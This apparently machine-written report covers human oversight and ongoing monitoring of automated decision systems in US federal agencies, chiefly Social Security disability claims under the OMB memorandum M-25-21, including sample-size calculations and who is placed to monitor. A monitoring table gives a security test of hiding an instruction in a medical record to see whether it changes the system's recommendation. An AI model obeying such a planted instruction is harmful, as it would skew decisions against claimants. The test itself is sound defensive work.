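# Human Monitoring of Automated Decisions in US Federal Agencies, and Its Cost in Efficiency

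## How federal agencies automate decisions and where people fit in

US federal agencies decide who receives a disability benefit, whose tax return gets an audit, whom the government detains and which treatments public insurance covers. For much of this work they use automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or recommends a decision about a person or a case, whether it follows fixed rules or learns from data. According to the Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the agency has used artificial intelligence (AI), which it now calls "super intelligence", for more than 20 years.

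*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House memorandum known as M-25-21, requires agencies to put minimum safeguards around AI that could have significant effects on people. Staff provide much of this protection by approving the software's output, watching it run or hearing appeals against the results. Their checks reduce the time savings that were a major reason to automate.

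### One disability claim, from application to appeal

Social Security's two disability programs, one for people with a work history and one for people with very low incomes, pay those whose medical condition keeps them from working. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, describe the system that rules on these claims as the largest of its kind in the United States. The official who decides a claim works through five questions in order:

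1. Is the claimant already doing substantial paid work? If so, the official denies the claim.
2. Does the claimant have a severe medical impairment that will last long enough (at least twelve months, or until death)? If not, the official denies the claim.
3. Is the impairment as severe as one of roughly 200 that the agency lists? If so, the claimant qualifies.
4. Can the claimant still do a job he or she held before? If so, the official denies the claim.
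5. Can the claimant do any other work that exists in significant numbers? If not, the claimant qualifies.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) receives about 2.2 million claims a year. Its field offices review them and pass them to state disability offices, where examiners make the first decision. The agency uses software to collect evidence before any examiner has formed a view. In *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026), an SSA official says that a data-sharing network now delivers complete medical records "within seconds or minutes".

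According to the Social Security Administration's (2024) inventory of AI uses, the Quick Disability Determination model then scores new applications to identify cases where an award is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain. The agency built the score from the application forms of millions of earlier claimants. Claims with high scores move to the front of the queue.

The examiner then reviews the file, which can run past 1,000 pages, about 80 percent of it unstructured, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). A task force of disability advocates, lawyers, union representatives and technology company staff produced the report. Some examiners use a program called IMAGEN. ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* describes it as turning the clinical text into data so that examiners can find the relevant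 passages. IMAGEN makes no explicit recommendation, but the task force points out that a tool of this type may pick out only evidence in favor of an award, and that an examiner who sees nothing picked out may infer that the claim should be denied. Nobody knows how many denials happen this way.

A claimant who loses can ask the state office to reconsider, with new evidence, and can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who reviews the whole claim afresh. Glaze and colleagues describe an experiment at this stage in which SSA staff trained a simple statistical classifier to estimate, from case data alone, the probability that a pending claim would end in an award. Staff generally worked first on the claims most likely to succeed, but the agency prudently withheld the estimates from adjudicators to avoid swaying them. The model marked about 10 percent of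 cases as likely awards, when the usual rate of fully favorable decisions was 2.5 to 3 percent. If both figures describe the same pool of cases, at most three in ten of the marked claims could have ended in a fully favorable decision. An error of that size does little harm when the estimates only set the order of the queue, but if the judge had seen them as recommendations to award, they would have been wrong most of the time.

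The Social Security Administration also uses generative AI to transcribe hearings, through a system called HeaRT. The agency's *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025) puts the saving at about $5 million a year. After a writer drafts the decision on a judge's instructions, a program called Insight can check the draft for roughly 30 kinds of quality problem. For example, it can compare an age-related regulation cited in the draft with the claimant's date of birth in the agency's records. Staff see a reminder in the interface that an alert is only a starting point for their own analysis.

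The final level of appeal inside the agency is the Appeals Council, whose staff run Insight on decisions that judges have already issued. For a limited time, they also used software to group similar pending cases into small batches, expecting that an official who had just researched a regulation would finish the next case on the same point faster. A claimant who loses at the Council can sue in federal court, but the vast majority of claims end within SSA.

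The software itself does not grant or deny the benefit at any of these points. A Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) official told Congress in July 2026 that a trained employee also decides every VA disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. In some state Medicaid programs, by contrast, algorithms allocate home care to disabled people, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance, which notes that some systems of this kind no longer include any human review.

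### The terms

A fixed-rule system applies rules that people wrote. Under Social Security's "Grid Rules", for example, the official answers the fifth question by looking up the claimant's remaining capacity for work, age, education and job history in a published table, which directs a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled". A learned system, such as the Quick Disability Determination model, derives its scores from patterns in past cases. A lawyer can find a mistaken rule by reading it, but finding a mistake in a learned system usually requires testing it on cases with known answers. Many systems, including Insight, combine the two approaches.

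People can be involved in automated decisions at several points. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and the usual terms for human oversight fit that sequence fairly well. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, software might stop payments while an analyst monitors a running count of the stops. *Review on appeal* happens later, and only if the affected person asks for it.

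That last condition matters because an agency that relies on appeals to find its errors misses the errors in cases that people stop pursuing. The National Academy of Social Insurance task force estimates that 48 percent of the initial denials that claimants appeal end in an award, and adds that many people who might have won drop out of the process.

An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. It may correct a mistake or introduce one, so the number of overrides alone does not measure the quality of review. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The task force regards it as largely unconscious and expects it to grow. Staff tend to question a new tool but may stop after some years of finding it mostly right. An agency's organization chart can therefore still show a human in the loop long after that person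 has begun approving recommendations with little or no checking.

### Why the two aims pull apart

Agencies automate to reduce delay and human inconsistency. In a letter to SSA about its AI, Senators Wyden and Crapo quote the agency's statement that its tools are meant to "improve the efficiency and consistency of disability determinations and decisions".

According to the National Academy of Social Insurance task force, Social Security disability claims awaiting a first decision rose from 523,000 in 2017 to 1.216 million in July 2024, and the average wait rose from 110 days to 231. Both have since fallen. International Business Times UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* reports 911,000 claims and a wait of 185 days at the end of September 2026, though the backlog had grown again over that summer. Nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final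 decision on appeal, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, cited by Glaze and colleagues. Decisions are also inconsistent, as some judges have granted 10 percent of the claims before them and others 90 percent.

Agencies keep people in the process for a different reason, which is that automated errors spread further. A program that misapplies a regulation gets every similar case wrong, in every office, until someone notices, whereas an examiner who makes the same mistake gets only their own cases wrong. In April 2026, the VA's inspector general reported on 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that left out findings in the veteran's favor and summarized the evidence incompletely, according to FedScoop. Bias can spread the same way. A system that learns from past cases has few examples of people with unusual conditions, and it may also reproduce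 any bias in the earlier decisions.

Human oversight and the goals of automation can conflict. The time a reviewer spends on a case reduces the time the software saves. Overrides also allow more of the personal judgment that the agency wanted to limit, since two reviewers may treat the same recommendation differently.

Backlogs and thin staffing push agencies toward automation, but the National Academy of Social Insurance task force expects overworked examiners to defer to the machine under those same conditions. At the July hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, which made it harder to keep a human in the loop, and that its tools often produced wrong information that slowed the remaining examiners down. Her account is a politician's summary of what staff had told her, so it carries less weight than a measurement would.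 It is still plausible that examiners do extra work when they cannot trust a tool and fail to check its output when they trust it too much.

### What the law asks of a procedure

American constitutional law mainly governs whether the procedure for deciding an applicant's case is fair, rather than whether the answer is right. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's property without "due process of law". In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over Social Security disability payments, the U.S. Supreme Court set out a test for how much process is due.

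George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved, according to LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case brief for students. The government ended his benefits anyway, without first giving him a hearing. In his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Powell considered whether the Constitution required a hearing before the payments stopped. The trial court had ruled that it did. By the Supreme Court's summary, the trial court reasoned that disability decisions may involve subjective judgments on conflicting evidence, so Eldridge deserved the same prior hearing that welfare recipients already had.

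The Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, together with the probable value of any additional safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the additional safeguard would cost.

Given that balance, a hearing after benefits were cut off was enough. The encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* notes that a beneficiary who won at that hearing received full back payment.

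The factors in the case apply readily to automated decisions, though the case didn't involve computers. The private interest is large. A successful disability claimant typically receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus Medicare coverage, according to Glaze and colleagues. The government's burden is the reviewers' time and the longer wait for everyone else in the queue.

The middle factor is the difficult one because it ties a safeguard's value to the errors it prevents. A human reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes costs money and adds almost no value under this test. The legal case for a human check therefore depends partly on how often reviewers correct wrong decisions.

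The National Academy of Social Insurance cites an estimate that officials reversed, at the first level of appeal, 71.6 percent of the fiscal 2015 benefit terminations that disabled workers appealed. These were terminations like Eldridge's. The figure is not an error rate for all terminations, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and they can bring new evidence. Still, it suggests that many people wrongly lost their benefits for a time. About 358,000 disability hearings were pending in the autumn of 2026, according to International Business Times UK, so people whose benefits are wrongly stopped can also wait a long time for a remedy.

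### Four views of how much checking is enough

The National Academy of Social Insurance task force holds that a person should decide every consequential case. It says agencies may automate routine administration but should never make software the final authority for denying a benefit. A rival view is that agencies should automate decisions and continually test the results. Glaze and colleagues come closest to this view, writing that "AI governance is quality assurance", but the tools they describe all leave the decision to staff.

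Others would have people review only the cases where a mistake is most likely or would do the most damage. Vought's memorandum applies that reasoning to whole systems by calling for safeguards in proportion to the expected risk. The task force takes a similar view in one respect, because it wants staff to use the time that software saves on claims with thin evidence.

The scholar Ben Green takes the most demanding position, arguing that an agency should not deploy a system until it has shown that the planned human oversight works. The National Academy of Social Insurance quotes a warning from NIST, the federal standards institute, that provides some of the grounds for this position. NIST warns that institutions tend to assume an overseer will govern a system adequately simply by being human, and that this assumption fails in practice without strong procedural and cultural support.

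## What continuous monitoring of a deployed system involves

*Ongoing monitoring* is repeated testing and human review of a system after deployment to find errors, changes and harms. An agency needs it to find problems that an examiner checking one recommendation at a time cannot see, such as the system making the same mistake in every office or making more mistakes than it did last year. White House policy requires ongoing monitoring of the systems with the most serious effects but leaves nearly all of the method to the agencies.

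### What M-25-21 requires

Vought issued M-25-21 in April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its safeguards apply to *high-impact AI*, which is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's rights, safety or access to government services. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on who may receive or keep a federal benefit, the allocation of care under public insurance, and risk assessments of foreign nationals for immigration or detention. The list does not include choosing tax returns for audit, so an agency has to apply the general definition to that use.

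An official who thinks that a listed use does not really meet the definition can take it out of the category by explaining why, in writing, to the agency's chief AI officer. For every use that stays in, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Complete an assessment of its likely impact before deployment, and update it periodically.
3. Monitor its performance and any adverse impacts after deployment.
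4. Train and assess the staff who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, and use it.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices, and a few appear to have missed the deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer has waived the requirement. Small, short pilot programs are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

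The monitoring clause requires "testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible" to find adverse impacts on the system's performance and security, including any that may break privacy or civil rights law. Agencies must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data, or the context in which staff use it. They must also mitigate the problems they find and keep proper documentation.

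Because the clause requires only periodic review, an agency could comply by testing the system and having staff check a batch of its cases from time to time. The clause doesn't specify an interval, a sample size, how to measure error, or how much error requires the agency to act. Vought also doesn't define "feasible", and it is unclear whether the word qualifies the testing or only the human review. An agency short of examiners has an obvious reason to interpret the word in its own favor.

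Other parts of the memorandum partly make up for this. The impact assessment must contain a schedule for reassessment, so each agency has to commit to some interval. It must also support the system's expected benefit with metrics or other analysis and compare it with the agency's existing process, which gives later reviewers a baseline. M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). The earlier memorandum required agencies to conduct human reviews at least once a year or after significant modifications, according to the National Law Review.

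### Systems that fall outside the duty

Vought's definition of AI excludes any system that follows only rules people wrote, as well as robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed clerical steps. A program that applied Social Security's Grid Rules would therefore need no monitoring under M-25-21, however many people it affected. The exclusion makes some sense, since written rules are easier to check than learned ones. But an agency cannot tell from reading the rules that a field office has been entering the wrong job history, or that a data transfer has been dropping dates of birth. It would find those errors only by checking finished cases, as it would with a learned system.

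The requirements do not exempt technically simple systems. A score with only a few parameters counts as AI if the agency derived it from data. When a program combines written rules with a learned component, as Social Security's Insight does, the requirements cover only the functions that rely on AI.

The words "principal basis" set another limit. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which advises agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring, including tools that help evaluate applicants, are generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that an AI tool's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and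 adopts the work. OPM adds that the official's own review has to supply the justification for the decision, and that the mere presence of a person does not create the exemption.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, replied that a tool can summarize candidates, make recommendations about them, and strongly influence who gets the job, yet still be exempt from every minimum practice. His objection is especially strong for monitoring. OPM's exemption depends on the official's review being independent, which an agency can check by measuring how often officials catch the tool's mistakes. But once the agency treats the tool as exempt, M-25-21 no longer requires it to measure anything.

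M-25-21 allows an agency to classify a system as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. If a benefits agency adopted OPM's reasoning anyway, it could exempt a program that summarizes medical files for examiners. Those examiners might read the whole file in the first year but only the summary by the third. The summary would then be a principal basis for their decisions, but the exemption would remain until someone decided to reconsider it.

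### Six kinds of monitoring

M-25-21 does not explain how to monitor a system, and there is no accepted manual. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for NIST after holding three workshops and reviewing 87 papers. They focused mainly on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning. The report describes what practitioners know about monitoring and where they have difficulty. Much of its evidence is practitioners' opinion rather than measurement.

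They sort monitoring into six categories. The examples below apply each one to an imaginary system that recommends decisions on disability claims.

| Category | What the agency wants to know | Example from a disability system |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Examiners decide a sample of old claims afresh and count how often the system's recommendation was wrong. |
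| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Technicians check that complete medical records reach the system from every state office. |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to the people using it, and are its outputs good? | Supervisors check whether examiners open the medical file before they accept a recommendation. |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Testers hide an instruction in a medical record to see whether it changes the recommendation. |
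| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Lawyers confirm that the system applies the current regulation and that denial letters explain how to appeal. |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Analysts look for a region or a group of patients whose awards have fallen without a medical reason. |

A system can do well in one category and badly in another. It could run without an outage and resist every attack but still recommend the wrong decision in a tenth of cases.

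The human factors category matters most where staff make the final decision, because accurate software does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people using it. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may have neglected this category, since it made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the excerpts from the literature. One workshop participant wanted to know how users change their behavior over time as they work with a system, which an agency cannot learn by testing only the software.

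### What complaints, appeals and override counts miss

Complaints, appeals and reviewers' overrides of recommendations already give agencies some signs of trouble, and an agency can count them without deciding any case again. None of these counts can substitute for an error rate, so M-25-21 is right to treat feedback and appeals as separate practices from monitoring.

Complaints come only from people who know that something went wrong and choose to report it. Rao and colleagues cite research by Dai and others, who note that people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or if they do not know they can. A claimant who receives a denial letter does not see that the software skipped a page of her medical record. She also cannot know that people with her condition lose more often than they should, because some harms are visible only across thousands of cases. People who receive money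 by mistake have little reason to complain.

Appeals are more informative, since an official reviews the claim again. But hardly anyone appeals a decision in their own favor, so appeals provide almost no information about wrongful awards. They also take time, so a system that began making a new kind of mistake in January might produce its first reversals the following year. Some reversals also rest on evidence that the first examiner never had. And if one group appeals less often than another, perhaps because fewer of its members have lawyers, a count of successful appeals will make the system look fairer to that group than it is.

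Override counts are the easiest of these to misread because they don't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, and two offices each override it 50 times per 1,000. In the first office, reviewers fix 40 mistakes and reverse 10 correct recommendations, which leaves 20 wrong decisions. In the second, they fix 5 mistakes and reverse 45 correct recommendations, which leaves 90, compared with 50 if they had accepted every recommendation. A very low count is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

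### One monitoring cycle

To learn the error rate, an agency has to decide some finished cases again. The cycle below is one way to meet the M-25-21 clause. In this hypothetical example, a machine-learning system recommends whether people on disability benefits still qualify. An examiner makes each decision, and the agency completes 200,000 of these reviews a year.

Monitoring begins with a log of each case, in which the agency records the input data, the software version, the recommendation, what the examiner saw on the screen, the decision and any reason for departing from the recommendation. With generative AI, the agency has to save the exact output, because the same input can produce a different answer the next time. The agency later adds the result of any appeal.

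Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that logs are difficult to collect when a system runs across separate pieces of infrastructure. A disability case, for example, can pass through a federal field office, a state office and a hearing office, and unless all three use a common case number, nobody can connect a recommendation to its later reversal. The logs also contain medical information. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found OMB had not clearly explained how agencies should audit AI systems that process sensitive data. If the agency bought the software, the supplier may hold some of the records, so the contract has to guarantee the agency access.

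Next the agency draws a *re-decision sample*, a random selection of finished cases that new examiners decide without seeing the system's output. The sample has to include cases that ended in the beneficiary's favor and cases that nobody appealed. Staff remove from each file the system's recommendation, the original decision, and any evidence that arrived after that decision. If they left the recommendation in, the new examiners might defer to it, and the exercise would measure their deference instead of the system's accuracy.

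The agency uses the new decisions to score both the software and the original examiners. For the software, it calculates how often the recommendation was wrong. For the examiners, it calculates two rates. The *detection rate* is the share of the software's errors that they corrected, and the *false override rate* is the share of its correct outputs that they changed to wrong ones. In the two-office example, the detection rates were 80 percent and 10 percent.

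This scoring assumes that the new decision is correct. Rao and colleagues list the lack of good *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer in each case, among the main barriers to monitoring. They cite Dolin and others, who describe ground truth after deployment as often late, expensive or unavailable. In disability cases, experts also disagree about the correct answer. Judges' award rates vary so widely that a single new decision can't establish which answer is correct.

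When examiners re-decide a sample of cases to check the software, their own mistakes can greatly inflate its measured error rate. Suppose the software and the examiners are each wrong in 5 percent of cases, independently of each other. Since each decision is a yes or a no, they will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 9.5 percent of cases. An agency that counted every disagreement as a software error would report nearly double the true rate. A reasonable remedy is to have two examiners decide each sampled case separately and a senior colleague settle the cases on which they differ. The examiners' rate of disagreement is also worth publishing, because it indicates how much of the apparent error comes from the difficulty of the cases.

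The agency then uses the scores to compare groups. It should compare error rates as well as outcomes, because the share of people who still qualify may differ between groups for medical reasons. The most important comparison for this system is how often it wrongly recommends stopping benefits, by age, sex, race, language, diagnosis and region. The agency can only compare groups that its data identify. The M-25-21 impact assessment should help, since it must describe, when applicable, any information in the data about groups that discrimination law protects.

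The agency also looks for *drift*, a change in performance caused by changes in the inputs, the users or the system. For example, hospitals might switch to a record format that the software reads badly, the supplier might release an update, or examiners might grow used to the software and spend four minutes on a file that once took them twenty. Staff can detect a change in the inputs without re-deciding any files, by comparing this month's files with those from before deployment. However, a change in the inputs does not prove that errors have increased. Errors can also increase while the inputs look the same, as when a new regulation changes the correct answer. To find out whether errors have increased, staff must re-decide a new sample of files.

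If the agency retrains the software on recent decisions, the training data will include decisions in which examiners deferred to the software's recommendations. Agreement between examiners and the software then rises every year, though accuracy may not improve.

An agency has to decide in advance which results will call for an investigation, because if it picks a threshold after seeing the results, it will be tempted to pick one that it has met. Workshop participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, but Rao and colleagues found no agreed standard for setting them. Participants also reported that it is often unclear what to do after a monitor raises an alarm. The agency also has to allow for false alarms. If it compares 20 pairs of groups at the usual 95 percent confidence level, it should expect about one apparent difference through chance alone.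 Investigators therefore read the cases behind an alarm and look for a common cause, such as a particular form, office or diagnosis.

If the problem is real, the agency fixes the system or switches it off. It might repair a data feed, retrain the model, or restrict the software to the types of case it handles well. Under M-25-21, an agency must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", and must stop using the AI if the agency cannot properly mitigate the risk. Each agency decides what level is appropriate. A major change to the software calls for a new assessment, because the old test results may no longer apply.

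Repairing the software does not help the people it has already harmed. If the agency has kept a good log, it can find every past case with the same fault and reopen it. The monitoring clause requires "appropriate mitigations" but does not mention reopening old cases, so an agency might fix the software and leave the earlier decisions in place.

### How many cases to decide again

One workshop participant complained to Rao and colleagues that people who monitor AI mostly ignore the uncertainty in their own measurements. For a re-decision sample, the main source of that uncertainty is easy to calculate. The number of cases an agency needs is

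n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the error rate it expects, e is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Suppose the agency expects an error rate of 5 percent and wants an estimate within 1 percentage point. Then

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825.

That is less than 1 percent of the 200,000 reviews in the example. The number of cases needed depends little on the size of the program, unless the program is small. An agency that decided only 5,000 cases a year would still need to decide about 1,340 of them again, more than a quarter of the total. Halving the margin of error to half a point requires four times as many cases, about 7,300. If the true error rate is 10 percent, a margin of 1 point requires nearly 3,460 cases.

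A sample large enough for the whole program can be far too small for a group within it. If a group makes up 10 percent of claimants, a simple random sample of 1,825 will contain about 183 of its members. The margin of error for that group is then about 3 points, so a measured error rate of 5 percent could mean a true rate of roughly 2 to 8 percent. A simple random sample would need about 18,250 cases to include 1,825 members of the group.

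The agency can avoid most of that work by *oversampling*, which means drawing more cases from the group than its share of claimants would warrant. It draws 1,825 cases from the group and 1,825 from everyone else, 3,650 in all. The combined sample overrepresents the group, so the agency calculates the error rate for the whole program by weighting the group's rate at 10 percent and the other rate at 90 percent. Each additional group it wants to measure this precisely needs its own 1,825 cases.

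Comparing two rates takes more cases than measuring one. If each rate has a margin of 1 point, the difference between them has a margin of about 1.4 points, so an agency that found error rates of 6 percent in one group and 5 percent elsewhere could not rule out chance. To measure the difference to within 1 point, it would need about 3,650 cases on each side. The same holds for drift, because comparing this year's error rate with last year's also means comparing two samples. Even an agency that monitored diligently could miss a modest rise in errors for some time.

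With figures like these, human review is hard to scale. Practitioners at the workshops pointed to the cost of keeping people involved, and Rao and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, said his department no longer had the staff or contract support to keep a human in the loop. He would rather give AI tools minimal privileges, let them do the work and report back, and continuously monitor the tools and the networks they run on.

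Rojas was talking about AI tools in general, and his proposal may suit many office tasks. For benefits decisions, it would cover the operational and security categories but leave out the most important part of functionality, which is whether the decisions are correct. Network monitoring can confirm that a program stayed within its permissions, but it cannot detect that the program wrongly stopped someone's payments.

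Another way to save labor is to have a second AI model grade the first. The second model can read every case and may well catch careless mistakes. But two models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then look like accuracy. So people would still have to check a random sample of the grades, including cases where the two models agreed. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated and human monitoring as an open question.

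They also record a participant asking, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The automated part can be continuous, because software can check every case every day for missing records, unusual inputs, recommendations that examiners accept within seconds, and sudden changes in the share of denials. Re-decision samples have to be periodic because they take up examiners' time. A sensible agency would draw them on a fixed schedule, with an extra one whenever the supplier updates the model, a regulation changes, or the daily checks find something unusual.

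## Who does the monitoring

M-25-21 makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for having a process to monitor high-impact AI, but lets the agency choose who draws the samples, reads the files and acts on the results. The possible monitors differ in what they can see, whether they can stop a system, and what they stand to gain or lose from the findings.

| Monitor | What they can see | Power to stop a system | Interest in the result |
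|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | The whole file, in their own cases | Can reject a recommendation but not switch the system off | Want correct decisions but have output targets to meet |
| Program quality staff | Cases from many offices | Can have a case corrected and report a pattern | Work for the agency whose errors they count |
| Chief AI officer | Every AI use in the agency, mostly on paper | Can enforce the minimum practices or waive them | Has to promote AI as well as control its risks |
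| Governance board | What its member offices bring to it | Depends on the agency, though its chair is very senior | Answers for the agency's costs and reputation |
| Independent reviewer | The impact assessment | None | May be a colleague of the people who want the system |
| Inspector general | Internal records and staff, if the agency cooperates | None, but can publish and recommend | Separate from the program but inside the department |
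| GAO | Records from many agencies | None, but can publish and recommend | Works for Congress |
| Vendor | The model, its code and its test results | Can change or withdraw the product, within the contract | Wants to keep the contract |
| Outside researchers | Data that agencies publish or share | None | Gain from striking findings |

Nobody in the table has a full view of the errors, the power to act on them and no stake in the outcome.

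### Staff who handle the cases

Caseworkers see the most detail, but only in their own cases. If one of them rejects a mistaken recommendation, the system keeps making the same mistake in other cases.

She also has a reason to agree with the software, because agreeing is quicker. In Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026), one employee describes managers who were losing staff to phone duty but still had to meet quotas for completed cases.

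According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM's hiring guidance considers an AI tool's output a principal basis for a decision, and the use high-impact, when officials ratify the output without independently reviewing the underlying record. Benefits agencies could apply the same test to judge whether their examiners are really checking the output.

Caseworkers can report problems as well as correct them. M-25-21 asks agencies to collect feedback from the users of high-impact AI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memorandum on buying large language models (the technology behind chatbots), gave agencies until March 2026 to create a process for staff to report outputs that violate its principles. These reports are useful for monitoring only if someone reads them together and looks for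 patterns.

Program quality staff are better placed to find one because they see cases from many examiners. AFGE, a union that represents Social Security employees, says that the agency's quality reviewers must check half of the disability cases from the states before payment starts. A check at that point can stop payments to people who don't qualify, but it would miss people whom the state wrongly turned down. The check also tests the examiner's decision rather than the software. Unless the agency has logged the software's recommendation, the reviewer can't tell whether the software led the examiner to a wrong decision.

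According to AFGE, managers in Dallas announced that each reviewer would receive ten new disability cases a day instead of eight, though a thorough review of one case can take a whole day. Ten cases in an eight-hour day leave 48 minutes for each. As a union, AFGE has an interest in describing its members as overworked, and its figures don't show how many errors reviewers miss at the faster pace. Even so, reviewers probably have to skim some files to keep up.

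### How M-25-21 divides the duties

One official must accept the risk of each high-impact system by signing its impact assessment. Vought wants agencies to delegate this to trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose someone accountable for what the system is meant to achieve. For a disability tool, that could be the manager of the claims operation. Vought's reason for delegating is speed, and such a manager also knows the program well. But a manager with a long backlog benefits from any tool that shortens it, while wrongful denials mainly harm claimants.

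In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that the person who oversees an AI system's output should not also benefit from its approval. They are writing about everyday review, but the reasoning applies at least as well to the decision to deploy the system, which affects far more cases.

Before the official signs to accept the risk, an independent reviewer has to examine the impact assessment and identify any concerns or gaps. Vought requires only that the reviewer work in the agency and not have helped develop the system. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official, who can sign despite them. Around the April 2026 deadline, NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed this review for the agency's one high-impact use, according to FedScoop.

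Vought doesn't explain why an insider is independent enough. The closest thing to a reason is in the *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memorandum, where the White House promises that accountability for AI will follow the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals". Insiders are also a practical choice because they know the program, may already have clearance to see confidential records, and can start without a new contract. The rule prevents developers from reviewing their own work, but a reviewer could still report to the manager who wants the system, and so may hesitate to criticize it.

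Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must first assess the risks of the particular system and find in writing that following the requirement would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certifies every year that it is still valid. The agency must generally publish a summary.

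The exception for agency operations could be wide. An agency with a long queue of claims might argue that it can't spare examiners to decide old cases again, and Vought doesn't explain how serious an impediment has to be. The chief AI officer also has mixed incentives, because the White House describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" but they also have to oversee compliance. An agency may give the job to its existing chief information officer, who may have helped buy the systems. The risk of a public failure gives the officer some reason to be strict, but monitoring failures may stay hidden for years.

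Large agencies must also have a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. Its members must include people responsible for privacy, civil rights, legal advice, statistics and budgets, so a civil rights lawyer on the board can challenge the office that wants a tool. Vought asks the board to coordinate and govern the agency's use of AI but doesn't require it to approve individual systems.

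The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has given its chief AI officer more power than M-25-21 does. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive in force since September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes one of these bans, which forbids the department to rely solely on AI output for arrests, civil penalties or denials of benefits. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can lift a ban without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and without an expiration date.

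A DHS waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so an officer who wanted to stop monitoring a high-impact system would still need to meet the conditions in M-25-21. Bowman's objection is strongest for the department's own bans, because M-25-21 contains no list of forbidden uses that would still apply after a waiver.

### Auditors and their access

An inspector general leads an audit office inside a department but outside its programs. This makes it easier to investigate a system that the program's managers would rather leave alone, as the VA's inspector general did with automated pension decisions. Inspectors general make recommendations, and management decides whether to carry them out. Sometimes they only describe a problem. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026), from the Treasury inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that about 30 percent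 of the IRS workforce had left in a year. The report made no recommendations, and TIGTA did not independently validate the IRS's data.

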